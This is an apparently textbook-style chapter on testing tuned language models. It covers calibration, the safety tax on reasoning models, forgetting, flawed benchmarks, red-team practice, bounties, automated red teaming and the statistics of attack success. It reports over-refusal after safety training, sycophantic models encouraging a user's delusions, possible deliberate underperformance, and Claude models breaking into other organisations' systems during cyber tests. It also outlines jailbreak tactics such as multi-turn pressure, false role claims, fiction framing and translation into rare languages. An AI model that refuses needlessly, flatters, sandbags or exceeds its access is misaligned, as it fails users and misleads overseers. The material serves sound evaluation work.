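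Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. On 100 of them it is 60% confident and gets 60 right. On the other 100 it is 90% confident and gets 75 right. The error is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$. If the model had been 75% confident on the second 100, the error would be zero but its accuracy would still be 67.5%, so a test that only counts correct answers can't detect the difference.

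GPT-4 was less well calibrated after tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error of 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 for the tuned one on a set of multiple-choice questions.

Pre-training and tuning reward different levels of confidence. If there is a 60% chance that A is the right answer, the pre-training loss is lowest on average when the model gives A a probability of 60%. A reward for correct answers is highest on average when the model always picks A, so tuning pushes the probability towards 100%. Testers can check how much information about uncertainty has survived by dividing all the model's log-probabilities by one constant, which they fit on separate questions. If this removes most of the calibration error, the model still separates doubtful answers from reliable ones but overstates its confidence.

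Tuning also reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on summarising and following instructions. The models trained with reinforcement learning performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but their outputs for any one input were much less varied, which a tester who sampled only one output per prompt would have missed.

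### What safety training does to reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tuned one of them, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. DirectRefusal, one of the two datasets they used, gives every request the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long chains of thought.

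| s1.1-32B | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Tuning on DirectRefusal halved the model's average reasoning score, possibly because it taught the model to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. We can't tell from the scores whether the model lost the ability to reason or only picked up this habit, but retraining it briefly might show which. A third of the average also comes from a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, on which the model went from 12 correct to 4.

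Another model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only about 1 point (two of 198 questions) on a graduate-level science test after training on SafeChain. SafeChain's responses came from a closely related model, so Huang and colleagues suggested that a model loses less ability when the safety data resembles its own outputs. The distilled model's safety also improved less than s1.1-32B's.

Xie and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar wording in the safety data causes the loss by having s1.1-7B reword the data before training on it. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the reworded data, it fell only to 48.7%, while average safety was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. On another dataset, STAR-1, rewording helped by only 3.4 points, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain every loss. The researchers also limited each response to 5,000 tokens,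 so a model can lose points for thinking too long. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on a broad knowledge test, half the score of the ordinary chat model it came from.

Other work has almost avoided the tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they computed the direction in which the weights should move for safety, $g_s$, and for reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflicted ($g_s \cdot g_r < 0$), they removed the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning:

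$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for very small steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average on five general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while the average safety score rose from 44 to 93. Models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters improved slightly on the same five tests, while the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on the one general test reported for it. With plain reinforcement learning on a single safety reward, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 3 to 4 points, far less than the losses from DirectRefusal.

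Although the average barely changed, the same model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. These percentages match 66 and 56 correct answers out of 166, so some of the fall could be noise. Over-refusal was a larger problem. The version with steady general scores refused 47.7% of harmless test requests that used alarming wording, up from 4.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%. The general tests contain few requests that sound dangerous, so a developer who checked only for retained ability would have missed the increase in refusals.

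### How far the model has moved

Before running a large benchmark suite, testers would benefit from knowing whether tuning is likely to have damaged any abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. When the models did about equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old scores, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal.

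The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task's prompts, averaged over the original model's responses. A developer can estimate it without any data on old tasks. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment where a small network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and 71% in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the 96% figure, which makes the prediction look more reliable than it is for language models.

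The toy experiment also suggests why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. It trains on the model's own outputs, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

InstructGPT seems to contradict this, because it lost more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. A plausible but untested explanation is that the rewards were different. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only success on the task, so a model that always succeeds cannot score any higher. A learned reward model can keep giving higher scores to increasingly strange responses, so tuning on it can move the policy much further from the starting model. InstructGPT's stronger KL penalty also failed, which is another reason to use KL divergence as an early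 warning and still run the ability tests.

Results also differ between models. Paramkusham tuned small models on medical, legal and financial text. Gemma-2 2B lost 6 to 7 points on TruthfulQA after medical and financial tuning, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after legal and financial tuning. A developer therefore can't rely on another model's retention results, even if the training data is the same.

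### Choosing what to test

A retention suite should test some abilities close to the tuning data and others far from it. If a developer tunes a model on medical conversations, nearby tests might cover medical knowledge and reading patient notes, and distant ones might cover programming and translation. The nearby tests show whether tuning improved the model's skill or only how it presents its answers, while the distant ones can reveal damage that labelers had no chance to notice.

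Less-used languages need separate tests because preference data is often mostly English. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages but often replied in English. When asked in Swedish for a short story about a frog, it wrote a competent story almost entirely in English, which a grader checking only the plot would have passed.

Testers should also test the model separately on long documents, since most tuning prompts are short. They can put the same fact at different places in texts of increasing length, then compare the lengths at which the old and new models start to miss it. They should include questions that require two facts from distant parts of the text, because finding one sentence is much easier than combining information from across a document.

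For tool use, a tester should record whether the model chose the right tool, wrote a valid command and finished the task. A tuned model may fail every task because it adds a friendly sentence to each command, which one line of instruction could fix. Testers should also measure calibration and the variety of the model's outputs separately, since accuracy can rise while both get worse.

### When the benchmark is at fault

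Benchmark results can be misleading in a retention check if models have seen the answers, the questions are too easy or the grading is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 real bugs from open-source projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes the project's tests. Models had seen answers to the benchmark, and there were errors in its grading.

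In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote only correct repairs might score as low as 84%, while one that had memorized the published repairs could score higher.

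A base model may pass some bug-fixing problems because it remembers details of the published fix. If tuning weakens that memory, the score falls even though the model programs as well as before. If the tuning data contains the answers, the model can memorise them, which hides a real loss of ability. Testers can guard against both errors by adding problems written after the training data was collected and by reading the solutions to every problem that the base model passed and the tuned model failed.

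Saturated benchmarks, on which models score near the maximum, can detect a collapse in ability but not a moderate decline. A model might lose much of its skill at difficult mathematics and still answer 98% of simple arithmetic problems correctly. The suite therefore also needs problems that the old model solves only some of the time.

### What a retained score leaves open

A tuned model could keep a perfect score on a cardiology exam and still tell a man with chest tightness that he has probably strained a muscle. The exam measures whether the model can identify the warning signs when asked. Whether it mentions them to a worried user who would prefer reassurance depends on what the tuning rewarded, and measuring that requires testing the model in such conversations.

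In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) tuned four models with DPO on people's moral judgements. The models largely kept their general abilities, with the largest loss being 3.7 points on a test of factual reliability, and they improved on English-language tests of moral judgement. But all four did worse on a Chinese-language test of harmlessness, and adversarial prompts worked on them more often. For Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 26.2% to 37.6%.

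A low score on a dangerous subject does not prove that the model lacks the ability, since it may be refusing or even underperforming on purpose. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, the chat model from which s1.1-32B was made gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions. After further training on reasoning problems, the figure was 60.4%. That training is unlikely to have taught the model much about those harms, so the original model could probably have given most of the same answers. Testers looking for a hidden dangerous ability have to try to bring it out, with many attempts and a brief retraining on the subject. Even if they fail, a more determined effort might succeed.

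## How is adversarial review before release carried out?

A red team adapts its next attempt to the model's last answer, as an attacker would, whereas most held-out sets, regression suites and capability benchmarks use prompts written in advance. Two red teams can therefore get quite different results from the same model. To interpret either result, a reader needs to know what the team was looking for, how long it had and what it could see.

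### Naming the threat

Adversarial review starts with a written statement of who might misuse the model, what they would want from it, and how much skill, time and money they have. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) singles out people with basic technical backgrounds whom a model could help to make chemical or biological weapons. Testing for that threat requires people who understand biology and can keep trying for weeks. A retailer worried that its shopping assistant might swear at customers doesn't need testers with that expertise or that much time.

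The person in the statement doesn't have to be malicious. The man with chest tightness wants to hear that he has strained a muscle, and he may keep pressing until the model agrees. A tester can play his part for ten messages and note when the model stops advising him to see a doctor.

The team then lists what it will try. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the procedure at Scale AI, a company that sells such tests. Its cybersecurity list covers eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Pairing each capability with each tactic gives a grid of 160 cells, which makes it easy to see what the team hasn't tried.

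### What the testers can see

A red team may work with the safeguards on or off, and some testers also see more than any attacker would. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave government red-teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores. If a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5, an outsider can't tell an attempt that scores 0.51 from one that scores 0.99. A tester who sees the scores knows that the first attempt nearly worked and can build on it. Testers with this access find faults sooner, so the time they take is a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

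Testers who work with the safeguards off can obtain what the safeguards are meant to withhold, so the developer has to vet them and keep records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 contractors had this access to Anthropic's models, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the weapon-makers it worries about. It added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

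### Experts, crowds, bounties and machines

Specialists can tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. A biologist may notice that a fluent set of instructions omits a critical step, or that an ordinary-looking remark supplies it. But few people have this knowledge and their time is expensive, so they examine a few subjects closely and do not review most of the model's behaviour.

Crowdworkers offer numbers and variety. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 of them to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say something harmful. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated how well the attack had succeeded. The team collected 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

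- a plain language model
- the same model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a version that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a preference model rated least harmful
- a version tuned on preferences by reinforcement learning

Larger tuned models were harder to attack, while the other versions showed no clear trend with size. The version that filtered its replies was the hardest to attack at every size, though often because it was evasive. Reviewers frequently disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Adding more crowdworkers also can't make up for a lack of expertise, because someone without training in chemistry can't tell whether the recipe they have extracted is real.

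A public bounty attracts people with unusual ideas and pays only for results. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, meaning one that works consistently across many topics, on a system the company had not yet released. Anthropic sought jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes. Rules like these concentrate effort on the worst outcomes, but they don't reward participants for reporting other problems, such as the model flattering its users.

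Automated red teaming allows far more attempts than people could make by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for another, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Their simplest method produced 500,000 questions, of which more than 18,000 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. By searching for other kinds of failure, they also found that the chatbot recited private training data and gave out real people's phone numbers as its own.

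They then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning to provoke offensive replies. In the most aggressive setting it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". This is over-optimisation again, with the attacker as the policy. Its questions kept exploiting the same weak spot, so thousands of recorded failures amounted to little more than one fault. An automated attacker also finds only the failures its grader can detect, and a classifier trained to detect insults won't flag bad medical advice.

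Developers therefore combine methods. Google DeepMind, for example, runs automated safety evaluations alongside manual red teaming by specialist teams, Business Standard reports.

### An automated system against a bounty

In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that was at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it decided in advance to judge this by whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

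On 19 October Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. It had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report, says the system is called Anvil and is built on Claude. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

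The result is unlikely to be luck. The 24 pairings aren't independent, because each question appears three times, but the system came out ahead on all eight questions, and the odds of that by chance are 1 in 256. The implications are less clear. Anthropic set the criterion, built the system and judged the findings, and the phrase "more substantial in aggregate" left it a good deal of discretion. The goal mentioned chemical weapons, but the comparison covers only biological ones. People and machine also worked on the same eight questions, so the comparison can't show which is better at noticing a danger that nobody had listed, which is a large part of the reason for inviting outside reviewers. And because the test targeted the classifiers, the result is little evidence of how well tuning has taught the model itself to refuse.

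Comparing calendar time exaggerates the difference in effort. The 430 hours were spread over seven weeks, or about 61 hours a week, which is less than two people working full time. An automated system runs day and night and can make many attempts in parallel, so a fair comparison of cost should also include the computing bill.

智东西 also reports that Anvil found its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, whereas human experts had needed about 102,200. Each figure is based on a single leak. If every request has a fixed chance of success, these figures are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 6 to about 9,000. Anvil was almost certainly more efficient, but the factor of 235 in the article's headline is a very rough estimate.

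Anyone with a capable enough model, including people who want the weapons, can try to build a similar system. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

### Scoring and reproducing findings

Red-teamers want their attempts to count, so it helps if somebody else scores them, using rules that the team wrote before testing began. At Scale AI, graders first score the request from the prompt alone because, as Oathout and colleagues explain, the same prompt looks innocent next to a harmless answer and malicious next to a dangerous one. The graders then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, someone given only an explanation would still need working code and a victim, while someone given working code would need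 only the victim.

The two scores together determine a finding's severity. For example, a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation because attackers can split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless.

In September 2026 the company gave 1,849 prompts to six models. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did worst, producing a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. These percentages come from responses to single messages, judged by a language model. This is an easier test than the one Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend, in which the model works as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and experts decide whether the product is dangerous.

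Before anyone repairs a fault, a second tester should reproduce it with the same model version, standing instructions, tools and reasoning setting. The model's answers vary from run to run, so a few failed repeats don't refute a finding. If an attack works one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten repeats will all fail, and it takes 22 repeats to bring that chance below 10%. The team should record how many attempts it made before the first success, because far more users will stumble on a fault that took three tries to find than on an equally severe one that took three thousand.

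### Retesting after a fix

Developers can repair a fault by retraining the model, retraining a classifier or changing the standing instructions. Anthropic's page about its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for responding to new jailbreaks. The company would rapidly retrain its classifiers and test them on newly discovered patterns and real-world scenarios. If it couldn't fix a fault immediately, it would adjust the model's prompt to reinforce the safety rules in the meantime.

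Checking a fix requires testing variations of the reported prompt as well as the prompt itself. Suppose a tester obtains dangerous advice by claiming to be a nurse, and the developer trains the model to refuse in that conversation. If the model then refuses self-described nurses but still helps a self-described pharmacist, the training has not fixed the underlying fault, which is that the model gives dangerous advice based on a claim it can't verify.

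To check whether a repair fixes more than the attacks used to train it, the team can group its findings by the idea behind each attack and leave some groups out of the training. If the repaired model also resists the attacks in those groups, the repair has probably fixed the underlying fault. Splitting the findings by wording would put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets, as random splits of preference pairs do. The tester who found the original fault should also try again to break the repaired model, preferably without knowing how the developer changed it.

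The fix may also make the model refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a safe dose. To check for this, Oathout and colleagues write four versions of a request on each topic and test whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. If it treats all four alike, it has learned to react to the topic rather than the risk.

Even a small rise in refusals can affect many people. Suppose 100 of every million biology questions are attacks that currently succeed, and a fix stops half of them but also blocks 0.2% of the harmless questions. For every million questions, the model then refuses about 2,000 legitimate ones to stop 50 attacks, or 40 for each attack. That trade-off is reasonable if the fix withholds instructions that could start an epidemic, but not if it only prevents a rude joke.

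Confirmed findings then go into the regression suite, along with similar harmless requests. The saved attacks remain useful for testing later versions of the same model but are much less useful for testing a different model, as OpenAI found when it tried its saved attacks on Claude.

### What outside reviewers add

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal tests on the other's public models. They published the results in August, despite a dispute. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month, after OpenAI programmers allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

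Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through public developer interfaces rather than products such as ChatGPT, and each relaxed some of its external filters for the other. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They left out o3-pro because it was incompatible with the interface their tools worked best with, and they could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning.

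An agent built on Claude played the users and invented their circumstances, and another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. When standing instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, usually after a simple, direct request. Inappropriate refusals were rare, though o3 scored high for them in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

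All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. When a simulated user seemed to have delusions, the models generally began by disagreeing and suggesting that the user get help. If the user ignored this, the models began to encourage the delusions after a few turns. A user who insists that his chest tightness is only a strained muscle puts the same kind of pressure on a model.

Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on 250 fairly arbitrary starting prompts. The models were also already in public use, so the exercise came too late to affect their release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results appeared.

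OpenAI (2025) put 60 forbidden questions to each model it tested, in about 20 variations, and the Claude models seemed slightly less resistant than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the errors, staff concluded that the automatic grader had produced most of the gap. It tended to mark a tactful redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success, and the Claude models redirected more often. The Claude models also didn't comply with some requests in less-used languages, apparently because they didn't understand them, so a later model with better language skills might comply.

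Another test replayed conversations in which OpenAI's red-teamers had persuaded OpenAI models to break their instructions. The Claude models did even better than o3. But the red-teamers had adapted each message to an OpenAI model's replies, and OpenAI cautions that these conversations may miss weaknesses in other models. The test also marked a model as failing if it had been told to speak only in verse but gave advice in prose to someone whose friend might be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model did this, and OpenAI considers it the right behaviour.

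Government institutes can carry out adversarial review before release. They have no product to sell, and they can draw on government expertise about weapons and cyberattacks that a company may lack. In 2024 the American and British institutes, now called CAISI and the AI Security Institute, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic launched it. They reported jointly that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

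Anthropic reports that a single evaluation is useful, but that sustained work with the institutes, with daily contact at critical moments, let the institutes find more complex vulnerabilities. Working this closely also makes the institutes depend on the company's cooperation. After Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic suspended outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The tests whose details the US government finalised in 2026 are voluntary.

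Reviewers also need to state which version they tested, because the developer may change the model after they finish. Anthropic's report on the safeguards it calls ASL-3 covers human red teaming of earlier classifier versions and tests of the pre-release versions in separate sections, so readers can see which results apply to the released system. If a report gives only the total hours of review, readers can't tell whether a fault found in March and a clean result from June apply to the same model.

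### The lack of agreed standards

A company can say it has red-teamed its model whether it spent an afternoon or six months attacking it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined industry exercises and the research literature. They found that exercises differed in what was tested, who tested it, what resources the testers had, and what decisions followed, and that the purpose was often vague. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on security theatre.

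A practitioner might argue that red teaming exists to find faults, not to certify a model, and that every fault repaired before release is a gain, however informal the search. This is a good reason to do red teaming but a weaker reason to cite it in a launch announcement, where customers will read it as a certificate.

Another reply is that developers can adopt standards before others agree on them. Scale AI's graders work from written rules, and Anthropic published its criterion for the automated system eight months before the result. Ryan reports that Anthropic also urges developers to check AI graders against human experts and to document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results. Red teams can follow this advice only in part because publishing a severe jailbreak would help people use it, so the most important findings are the hardest for outsiders to check.

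Giving independent evaluators access inside the company would avoid this problem, because they could examine the attacks without publishing them. Anthropic has committed to embedding such evaluators and has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support them. The proposal is to cover who pays the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The value of the arrangement will depend on these details, since an evaluator who relies on the developer for both fees and access has an obvious incentive to be lenient.

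## How much does a clean adversarial test prove?

When a red team finds no faults, the model may be sound, or the team may have made too few attempts or the wrong ones. Developers can use statistics to check whether the team made too few attempts. To learn whether it tends to make the wrong ones, they have to test the team on models whose faults they already know.

### No failures in 520 prompts

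Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of harmful requests, and a tester sends it $n$ of them, drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this bound the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the bound is about 0.57%, which allows more than 5,700 failures in a million similar conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

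A model with a true failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. This does not make it 95% certain that the true rate is below the bound. With 520 prompts, a model is more likely than not to pass only if its rate is below about 0.13%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Developers can compute the bound from numbers they already have, but few benchmarks encourage them to do so. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly on pass or fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals.

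The rule assumes independent prompts, but many benchmarks include several rewordings of the same prompt. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%.

A clean result also applies only to requests drawn the same way as those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set, with 9,089 requests from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Most of those users weren't attempting an attack, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. But if a test has no prompts in which a man insists that his chest tightness is a strained muscle, a clean result gives no upper limit on how often the model gives in to such a user.

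### Trying again

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

An average attack success rate of 1% per attempt can arise in very different ways. If every request has an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts per request will succeed at least once on about 63% of requests. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, 100 attempts per request will still succeed on only 1% of requests. Testing each request once can't distinguish these cases.

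Real models fall in between. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. By the rule of three, each request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 tries has a failure rate below about 0.03%.

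Repetition also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as failures for a model that never failed. The Olmo result suggests false alarms were much rarer than that in this experiment, at least on Olmo's answers. A crude grader can raise far more false alarms. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unaltered harmful requests. A program that looked for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, while a model grader with written criteria found one for half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant to the request.

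Attackers differ as much as requests do. In a public competition from 16 to 27 November 2026, described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got past the models' safeguards 157,308 times (2.8%). If every message had been equally likely to succeed, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one success. Yet 74% of participants never succeeded. Some no doubt gave up early, but success probably depended a good deal on who was attacking and which model they chose. Skilled attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are more likely to work than their first.

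### Comparing success rates

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. Two such rates are comparable only if the tests used similar prompts, allowed the same number of tries and defined success the same way.

Many published comparisons of attacks are flawed because they allow one attack more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival attack. The rival attack got one answer per request, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. Even if each try had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent tries would succeed 98% of the time.

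Chouldechova's team also sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study used the same requests and gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries. The best method reached 88% on this model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success of elaborate jailbreaks may come from repeated tries.

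The number of tries can change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that keeps rewriting the request with one that wraps it in science fiction. On Vicuna 7B, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack could draw one. When both were limited to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the rewriting search worked, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal without that complication, in which one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was worse than another on the first attempt but ahead by the fifteenth.

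Reports often don't make clear what they are counting. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful results on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the rate per answer is relevant because users receive individual answers. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful answers, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

Prompts can be unsuitable too. The "harmful" requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the study's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A model that answered the other nine would have received a worse safety score despite doing little or nothing wrong.

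The definition of a successful attack is harder to settle. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then had eight automated graders score the same 1,040 responses, which came from two Llama models that each answered the same 520 requests under the same attack.

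| Grader | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 could appear safer in a paper that used the HarmBench classifier and less safe in one that used the moderation tool. The annotator found a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the disagreement came from identifiable faults. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator did not, and 32 of these appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier mostly missed fake news and fake reviews. The human labels are a useful reference point, but they came from one person and may contain errors.

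Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger gap. They translated requests into four less-used languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and kept the attack's best result for each request. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases across three models when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when the stricter model grader judged the answers. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

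A grader can distort a comparison between two models even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose each model fails on half of its attempts, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it catches 90% of real failures but also flags 30% of harmless answers, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of real failures and flags 16% of harmless answers, so the measured rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a grader's errors separately for each model and each attack.

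A clean result is also weaker evidence if the classifier misses failures. In Wan's experiment, the HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 failures the annotator had labelled. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test of 520 prompts would be about 1% instead of 0.57%.

### One message or a conversation

Cisco compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from five developers. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, it used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks across more than 1,400 conversations. On average, each model received about 2,000 single prompts and just over 90 conversations, with about five attacks per conversation.

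GPT-5.4 rose from a success rate in the low single digits to nearly 25%, roughly nine times as high. Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%, and the Claude models from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate in conversation, 88%, but turning on its reasoning mode cut this by more than 40 percentage points.

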